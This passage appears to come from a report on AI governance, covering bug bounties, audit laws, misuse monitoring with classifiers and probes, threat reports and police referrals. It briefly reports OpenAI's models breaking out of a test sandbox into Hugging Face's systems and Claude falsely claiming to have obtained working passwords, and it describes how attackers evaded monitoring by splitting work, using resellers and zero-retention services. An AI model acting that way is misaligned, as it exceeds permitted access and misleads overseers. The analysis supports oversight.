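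Some companies run "bug bounties", which pay people who report flaws. These traditionally cover software faults, such as one that exposes other customers' conversations, but some developers have extended them to model behaviour. In 2025, for example, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a method that reliably got past its safeguards on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A bounty helps the company learn of flaws early, but the company also decides which flaws qualify and may require the finder to keep quiet.

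Researchers who test a company's safeguards without an invitation often have to break its usage policy, and the company may close their accounts or threaten to sue. The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. Companies can still sue, however, and the policy may not cover someone who is testing a chatbot for dangerous advice instead of looking for a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues therefore want developers to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish researchers who follow set rules.

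The Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement in March 2025 under which its member developers share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and worrying new capabilities. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that three members have used the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by collecting large numbers of outputs. Copying costs all three money, so each gains by warning the others. A company has less reason to disclose a flaw that embarrasses it alone, and competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. Deployers outside the Forum have to wait for a member to warn them or publish the information.

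The number of flaws to share is likely to grow, and finding them faster helps only if they can also be repaired faster. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an August open letter whose signatories expected AI-enabled cyberattacks to become more frequent and complicated in the coming months. They also said that AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, is an extreme case. No single company owns a widely used algorithm, and fixing a weakness means replacing the algorithm in every product that uses it, which can take years. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the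 US government first. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives details of an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings do concern algorithms now in use, according to Britain's cybersecurity agency. Publishing the methods could therefore help attackers target anyone who has not yet switched away from those algorithms.

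The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the claim. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A subtler result, such as the one on AES, needs experts to examine it. Independent cryptographers can't do either for the December findings without names or methods. The British agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, 2026), but the public can't see the evidence.

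Telling one government first also gives that government an advantage, because its intelligence agencies could exploit a weakness before other countries and the owners of affected systems know about it. But a government can also brief allies, as the United States did with Britain, and press the operators of critical systems to switch to the replacement standards. Secrecy may not protect vulnerable systems for long, because if two companies separately found such weaknesses, a third with a comparable model may find them too. Owners of these systems can at least begin work without knowing the method, since the replacement standards are already public.

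### How the promises have held

Companies have been worst at keeping their promises to stop development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, regularly grades nine leading companies. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the institute found in its latest index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger points. The institute is not neutral, since it organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the companies' own documents support much of the finding.

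Anthropic made the clearest change to its promises. In its 2023 policy, it promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that unilateral commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

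Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often don't show clearly whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security on its own. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such change. Google DeepMind has also warned in its framework that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

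A pause by one company would achieve little if an equally capable rival released a similar model a month later. But every developer can make this argument about its rivals, and the pressure to drop a safeguard is greatest when competition is closest. The public would then lose the protection when it is most likely to need it. Whether a lone pause would help depends largely on how far behind the rivals are and whether it would persuade them or a government to act. No leading developer has tried a general pause, so there is little evidence either way.

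Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a narrower pause in August 2026, when OpenAI stopped some internal work on a model called Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. The model had reached a threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI said its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause is better evidence of restraint than a published policy, because it delayed the company's own work. But OpenAI itself decided which work to stop and when the controls were good enough.

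If competition undermines the promises, a law that binds every competitor is an obvious remedy, and some developers now ask for one. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, it asked California to extend the law to cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect established developers from smaller rivals, but that the rules might still be needed.

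### Lessons from chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that its members had to join. Members pledged to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In its early years the programme did not require outside inspection, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

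King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used a federal inventory of toxic emissions to follow several thousand chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. For each facility, they weighted emissions by toxicity and compared the total with their estimate for a facility of that size and line of business. They then compared companies in the programme with those outside it.

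Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions fell across the industry, so the association could truthfully have reported that its members were improving, but the comparison with non-members gave no evidence that the programme had caused it. King and Lenox concluded that dirtier companies could use membership to improve their reputation without doing the work. Membership was not random, so hidden differences between members and non-members may explain part of the gap.

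The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied nearly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent. A plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the owner's own plant and injures its staff, while routine pollution mostly harms neighbours. By that reasoning, self-regulation of AI should work better against theft of a developer's model than against use of the model to scam strangers.

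US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the US belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other operators visit each plant about every two years, watch the staff at work and grade the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential but discusses the grades with the operators' chief executives, who can see whose plant is doing badly. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

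Joseph Rees (1994) describes the limits of peer pressure in *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner did not change enough until the federal regulator used its power to close the plant. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut it in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

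The evidence that INPO made reactors safer is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Emergency shutdowns and other serious events became much rarer after 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules in those years, and every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Rees can show how INPO got companies to change. It relied on inspectors from outside the company, grades that affected money and careers, and a regulator that could step in, all of which Responsible Care at first lacked.

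The structure of the nuclear industry also helped. Operators were few and ran similar plants, and an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. Most sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. Frontier AI developers are also few, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules on all. But they compete for the same customers and staff, which makes it harder to let a rival's engineers inspect a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't grade its members, and no insurer has comparable power over them. Independent audits under state law could fill some of these gaps.

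### Audit laws in Illinois and California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law borrows many of its other duties from California's and New York's laws. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year.

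Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its own premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any important deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

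The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security, but has to describe and justify what it removes as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it on the same grounds, so the officials who enforce the law may not see the passage that would matter most to them.

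The audit tests compliance, including with the developer's own framework, so a developer can receive a clean report by following a lenient one. The security standards described earlier have the same weakness, since they require tests but no particular result. The Illinois law does prevent some evasions by banning materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires a developer that makes an important change to its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. An auditor could show that a company had ignored its own promise to hold back a model, but has no duty to judge whether the promise was strict enough.

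It is also unclear who will do the audits. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards exist for company accounts, but nobody has agreed an equivalent for the safety of frontier models.

California has started by setting rules for auditors before requiring audits. An early version of SB 53 included an annual audit, but the final law did not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several other bills that contained an audit requirement in some version. By July 2026 one had become law without the requirement, the governor had vetoed another, and the rest were still pending. The committee traces the lack of an audit law partly to trade associations' objection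 that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". The problem is circular, because few firms will train auditors for work that no law requires.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 meant to develop the AI auditing profession. He linked them to "concerns raised in recent incidents", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, independence and methods, and set procedures for suspending or removing auditors. Companies don't have to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney,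 the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary.

The second law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) says the term covers assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

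SB 813 became much weaker on its way through the legislature. The 2025 version would have given developers with a certified model some protection from lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). By July 2026, the bill instead proposed a state commission that would set minimum and advanced safety standards. Amendments in August removed the commission and the standards. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed those cuts but still considered a California scheme premature. OpenAI supported both laws.

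The remaining provisions of SB 813 could still affect lawsuits over harm from AI systems. A defendant's audit under a recognised standard would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Like compliance with a published standard in a negligence claim, the audit would be evidence of care that the claimant can rebut. This gives developers some reason to buy an audit voluntarily, particularly if they expect to be sued.

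The two states' timetables are poorly aligned, because California's criteria for auditors are due on the day Illinois starts requiring audits, and California's register may open a year later. Illinois developers could choose auditors that meet the California criteria, but the law doesn't require them to. A draft federal bill from June 2026, which Congress has not passed, would combine the two approaches by licensing verification organisations and requiring large developers to use them twice a year.

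### Who should pay the auditor

In both states the developer may choose and pay its auditor. Illinois bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and both states forbid payments that depend on the result. Supporters of private audits argue that governments lack the staff and expertise to do the work, as does the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Charging developers puts the cost on the companies that create the risk, and auditors who know the technology may notice problems that a general inspector would miss. Company accounts are audited the same way, by licensed auditors who risk their reputation and may be sued if they approve false figures.

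The objection is that an auditor paid a fixed fee still wants to be hired again. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor, even if nobody says why. This pressure is strongest when an auditor has few clients. Only a handful of developers are large enough to fall under the Illinois law, so losing one could cost a specialist firm much of its income.

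Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this objection in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

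Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it whether the pool, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most. An AI audit would be harder to check than a pollution audit, because a second inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney, while two honest auditors could disagree about whether a safety team has enough authority.

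AI evaluators can also depend on the companies they investigate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models into the company Hugging Face. The investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong, but an outside investigator would struggle to do such work if the company under investigation refused to help.

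According to the California Assembly committee, Anthropic, which would itself face these audits, has proposed paying evaluators with government money or pooled funding so that they don't depend on any one developer. It also proposed that evaluators be largely free to publish their concerns, as long as they protect confidential information. Another option is to stop auditors from moving straight to a job with a client. An early version of AB 1405 would have made them wait 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit.

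Neither Illinois nor California created a pool of money or gave the state the power to assign auditors. The Illinois law does require each report to list the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and to be signed by the lead auditor. Unless the developer can justify redacting the names, readers will be able to see whether it hires a different auditor the year after a critical report.

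## Monitoring a service for misuse

People misuse generative AI tools every day, while an auditor may visit a developer only once a year. A usage policy that forbids fraud won't stop a fraudster unless the developer notices the violation and acts on it. Developers therefore monitor their services in stages, starting with quick automated checks on most traffic and ending with investigators who may spend days on a few accounts.

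### From the log to the ban

Monitoring depends on records. For a chatbot, the useful records are the prompts and answers, their times, and details of how each user registered and paid. For an agent, Sidhu and colleagues add its actions and any change to its task or permissions. They also want companies to record their own decisions, such as changes to the tool after release. With records of both the tool's use and the company's decisions, an investigator can tell whether a user got past a safeguard or an engineer had switched it off.

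The first check runs while the user waits. A classifier, often much smaller than the model it protects, scores each prompt and answer for signs of forbidden content. If the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the exchange or flags it for review. Some developers also use probes, which look for similar signs in the main model's internal calculations. The company chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more misuse but also more legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

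A check this fast can't use much context. Developers therefore pass flagged conversations to slower classifiers, which use more computing power and can assess, for example, whether the earlier questions sound like a nurse's.

Both kinds of classifier can miss harm spread over many ordinary-looking conversations, so developers also periodically search their stored logs for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to pose as members of more than 20 dating apps while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges.

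Broad searches for misuse also turn up a lot of innocent work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

Human investigators then have to judge what the software has found. They work out which accounts belong together, who controls them and what those people are trying to do, often with evidence from outside the service. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), investigators linked a group of ChatGPT accounts to hacking groups that security firms had already described. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

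A model may refuse a request, or a classifier may block it, before any person is involved, but the misuse may continue. Anthropic reports that in one Iranian case Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, though the safeguards worked less consistently on smaller pieces of the same project. A refusal is still useful to monitors, who can look at what the account asks for next.

After an investigation, the company can demand proof of identity, ban the accounts and the organisation behind them, and share its findings with other companies. It can also warn the victims and, in some cases, refer the user to the police. Developers use similar methods to monitor agents they are still testing, where the danger comes from the model rather than a customer.

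### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Monitoring requires several stages because misuse is rare. In an example with invented figures, a service handles a billion conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is malicious. The first filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The second filter examines these flags and keeps 90 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones.

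| | Malicious | Harmless | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first filter | 9,500 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.9% |
| Kept by the second filter | 8,550 | about 10,000 | about 46% |

More than 99% of the conversations the first filter flags are harmless, even though the filter sounds accurate. If the company banned users on that evidence alone, nearly everyone it banned would be innocent. Almost half of the conversations left after the second filter involve misuse. At ten minutes each, reviewing these 18,550 conversations takes about 3,100 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about 390 reviewers. Without the second filter, the company would need about 21,000 reviewers.

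This calculation assumes that the two filters err independently, so the second is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation that the first wrongly flagged than any other harmless conversation. Real filters probably share some mistakes. For example, both may flag a crime novelist's questions about poison. If the second filter kept 10 per cent of the false flags instead of 1 per cent, the company would need about 2,300 reviewers.

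Together the filters miss 1,450 malicious conversations a day. That matters less when the same person offends repeatedly. If each malicious conversation had an independent 14.5 per cent chance of getting through, three in a row would all get through only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Independence is doubtful here too, because someone whose malicious requests look harmless will probably keep writing similar ones.

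The company also has trouble finding out how much misuse it misses. Reviewers who picked at random from the remaining conversations would have to read nearly 700,000 to expect to find one malicious example. Planting malicious test conversations and counting how many the filters catch takes less work, but it measures performance only against the kinds of misuse that the testers thought of.

### What developers have caught

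Much of the public evidence about misuse comes from threat reports that developers publish themselves. One of the best known, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

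Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers had lied about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It hasn't said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers went unnoticed. Claude's errors hampered the attackers, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

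Other cases surfaced through tips. A group of investigators called All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a user who had returned to its platform after a ban, and Anthropic then found an account mass-producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a Cambodian network running investment, romance and gambling scams. WhatsApp carries the messages in such a scam and OpenAI's tools may have helped to write them, so each company can see a different part of it.

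An investigation may also start from public material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) recounts how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a fake Israel-based think tank with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Some users reveal their misuse in the text they submit to the service. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the people behind a set of influence accounts asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that explained how they kept their activities secret.

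Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on records from Gemini, Google's model, and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations after a break-in. Mandiant's work lets Google start an investigation from a victim's computers as well as from an account. The same month, Google announced that it had found an attacker with a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believed the attacker had developed the tool with AI. The attacker planned to use the tool widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

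Detection times vary greatly, and the reports seldom give enough dates to calculate them. In one of the faster cases, in May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Anthropic investigated and banned the associated accounts within the month.

Other cases went on for weeks. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models had confined the work to two of its weakest, which reduced the help Claude could give. Attackers used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks. Anthropic dates signs of coordination among some 70 fake news sites to 11 September 2025, but its report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards,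 which suggests that the ban came at least eleven weeks after the first visible sign.

Providers usually responded to misuse by banning accounts, which achieved more when the operation depended heavily on the model. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian campaign that had set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These recruits produced much of the centre's published material. OpenAI could close the ChatGPT accounts but had no power over the centre. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped further design work, but the finished system ran on local models and kept operating.

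### What the threat reports leave out

Developers choose which cases to publish, so their reports can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and picked them for being notable or new. Totals are also hard to interpret. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If that figure doubled the next year, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or more customers. Bengio and colleagues found that harms such as AI-assisted scams and blackmail were well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remained limited.

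Published cases of misuse probably over-represent careless users, because more discreet ones are harder to find. Several of the Iranian operators in Anthropic's report named their own institutions in conversation, and a man running a fake news operation in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, is hard to interpret for the same reason. The models' stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, or attackers may have used the models undetected.

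Readers also can't tell from the reports how much difference the model made. A developer sees the requests and the answers but often can't follow an operation once it leaves the service. To learn more, the developer would have to find the victims or compare the attack with a similar one carried out without AI. The reports also contain little information about innocent customers whom the company banned by mistake, although a monitoring system that banned thousands of them would be working badly.

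Developers also have an interest in the cases they report. Reporting a disrupted attack makes a company look vigilant, and Anthropic devotes much of its latest report to accusing Chinese competitors of copying its models. That is a reason to look for corroboration, which exists for some cases. Microsoft published its own account of how a Russian espionage group reached hotel guests through the wifi, and journalists had described one surveillance company's products three years before Anthropic banned an account linked to it.

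One of the few measurements of what automated monitors miss concerns production incidents rather than misuse. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. As mentioned earlier, people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automated monitors also raised more false alarms for generative AI, at 11.0 per cent against 3.8 per cent elsewhere.

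These were service faults, not misuse. About half of the serious incidents that the researchers studied in depth involved slow or failing service, more than a third involved failed deployments, and 3.8 per cent involved malfunctioning content filters. The monitors performed poorly partly because the services were new. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and many monitors had been adapted from tools for other services.

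The 38.3 per cent figure therefore can't serve as an estimate of how much misuse automated detection misses. Customers complain when a service stops working, but a fraudster won't report a successful fraud, and the victim may not know that a model wrote the messages. People outside the company may therefore report a smaller share of misuse than of faults. The tips from WhatsApp and All Eyes on Wagner suggest that outside reports are still useful, so a company should make it easy for victims, researchers and other companies to send them.

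### Privacy and retention

Monitoring intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. In the example above, reviewers read about 10,000 harmless conversations a day, or more than 3.6 million a year. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Some of them, possibly including those who most need help, would stop if they thought a stranger might read the answers.

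Companies can make monitoring less intrusive by having software screen conversations first, replacing names with codes before a reviewer sees the text, and recording which employee opened which conversation. Sidhu and colleagues caution that privacy concerns remain even then, because people may still be identifiable. For example, a conversation about a rare disease in a small town may reveal who wrote it even without a name. Improving the filters helps more than hiding identities better, because reviewers then read fewer conversations that were flagged by mistake.

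Companies face a similar conflict over how long to keep their logs. Long retention helps investigators reconstruct a slow campaign, but it also creates a store of private conversations that a thief could steal or a court could demand. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. OpenAI keeps its API logs for up to 30 days by default, so an investigator who discovered a six-week campaign on its last day could have lost the logs from the first twelve days. A company can keep flagged conversations for longer and delete the rest, but this helps only if the misuse was flagged at the time.

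When a customer has zero data retention, such as a hospital or law firm bound by confidentiality, investigators have no stored text to search, though automated checks can still run during the conversation. Others can exploit this arrangement, as the chikungunya case shows. Anthropic found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to AI models from regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide what the researchers wrote. Its operator regained access within days of the ban in May, and the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

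One response is to make retention a condition of using the most capable models, as Anthropic does for its recent models on Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic also argues that developers should offer advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. These measures would stop many anonymous users, but they would also force an honest hospital to choose between its confidentiality rules and the best model. The hospital could instead keep the logs itself and investigate whenever the developer's automated check raises an alarm. That would work for a hospital, but not for a customer such as the virology platform, which did not want to catch its own users.

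### Divided work and resold access

A developer that holds the relevant logs may also see too little of a project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Users may also divide work within a single service. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, spreading the work over many sessions. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

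Developers can address this by investigating organisations instead of single conversations. Registration and payment details can link accounts whose requests look unrelated, and developers can share their findings with one another, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case. But each company still has to recognise the part of the project that takes place on its own service. A request for a price quotation looks much the same whether the buyer is a university or someone evading sanctions, as Anthropic found when it investigated a Russian procurement manager.

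Resellers make it harder to know who the user is. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and a grey market supplies people there. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who would appear to a monitoring system as a single heavy user. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them, a scientist, drafted an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox.

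Thieves supply part of this market by stealing the keys that companies' software uses to connect to a model. They use the keys themselves or sell them. The owner pays the bill, and the misuse appears in the logs under the owner's name. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. Anthropic advises customers to guard these keys as carefully as any other password to a live system, and to buy access only through authorised channels.

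Bans alone have limited effect on organised resale. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and can require suspicious users to verify their identity. Identity checks make each new account more expensive for a reseller. They also burden legitimate users, particularly people without the right documents and dissidents with good reason to remain anonymous. A provider can limit that burden by checking only accounts that show signs of resale, but it will then miss resellers whose accounts show none.

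### Models that nobody monitors

None of these remedies works for an open-weight model on someone's own computer. A cloud company that rents out an open-weight model can monitor its customers, but those customers can run the model elsewhere. This also limits monitoring of closed models, because users who lose access can switch to an open-weight one. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences. The researcher had already connected that software to a model on an internal network, so losing Claude may have slowed the project but did not leave the researcher without a model.

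The main alternative to monitoring is to make the model less dangerous before releasing it, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This approach needs no logs, invades nobody's privacy and can still have some effect when the model runs on a private computer. But it weakens the model for everyone, including security teams testing their own networks. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power could also train some of the missing knowledge back in. And much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which the developer would not want to remove.

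## Deciding when to tell the police about a user

When monitoring identifies a user who seems dangerous, the company can ignore the conversation, ban the account, steer the user towards help or tell the police. Its reviewers usually have only the text and some account details, so they can't check whether the user owns a gun or is writing a novel. Most conversations that filters flag are harmless.

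A ban stops the tool from helping with an attack, but the company can no longer see what the user does, and the user may open another account or switch to another model. Offering help suits people who are mainly a danger to themselves. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). No police force could visit them all, and armed officers can make a crisis worse. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* notes that OpenAI does not automatically refer such cases to the police.

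OpenAI has since added steps between doing nothing and banning a user. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, describes measures from October 2026 that will let ChatGPT end a chat when someone seems fixated on seriously hurting another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. A parent can lock up a gun without involving the police, though an alert could backfire if the parent is the intended victim.

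### What "imminent" and "credible" mean

OpenAI publishes the fullest rule for referring users to the police of any developer discussed here. In August 2025, the company wrote that it "may refer" cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", Al-Sibai reported in the magazine Futurism. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 28 April 2026) sets out the current rule. A trained reviewer reads each flagged exchange in context and passes the most serious cases on for deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

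OpenAI doesn't define "imminent" or "credible" in the rule. In ordinary use, "imminent" refers to how soon the violence might happen, and "credible" to whether the user means it and could do it. A message naming a school, a weapon and a date would meet both tests. OpenAI now accepts that a dangerous user may not mention the target, means or timing, but it hasn't said how many days count as imminent or how likely the violence must be. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a particular decision followed the rule.

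Anthropic has published less. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) examines two reports that the company made to police about six weeks apart. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and as of 4 September he had not been arrested or charged. In the second case, a Florida woman told Claude she would shoot up the sheriff's office, and the next night she said she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

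Brinsa criticises Anthropic's policies for setting out what the company may do without stating who decides, how quickly or against what threshold, though he doesn't argue that it should have stayed silent in either case. Meta's terms are similarly broad. Meta reserves the right to share information with police when it thinks this is reasonably necessary to prevent illegal activity, according to wording quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies.

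### Tumbler Ridge

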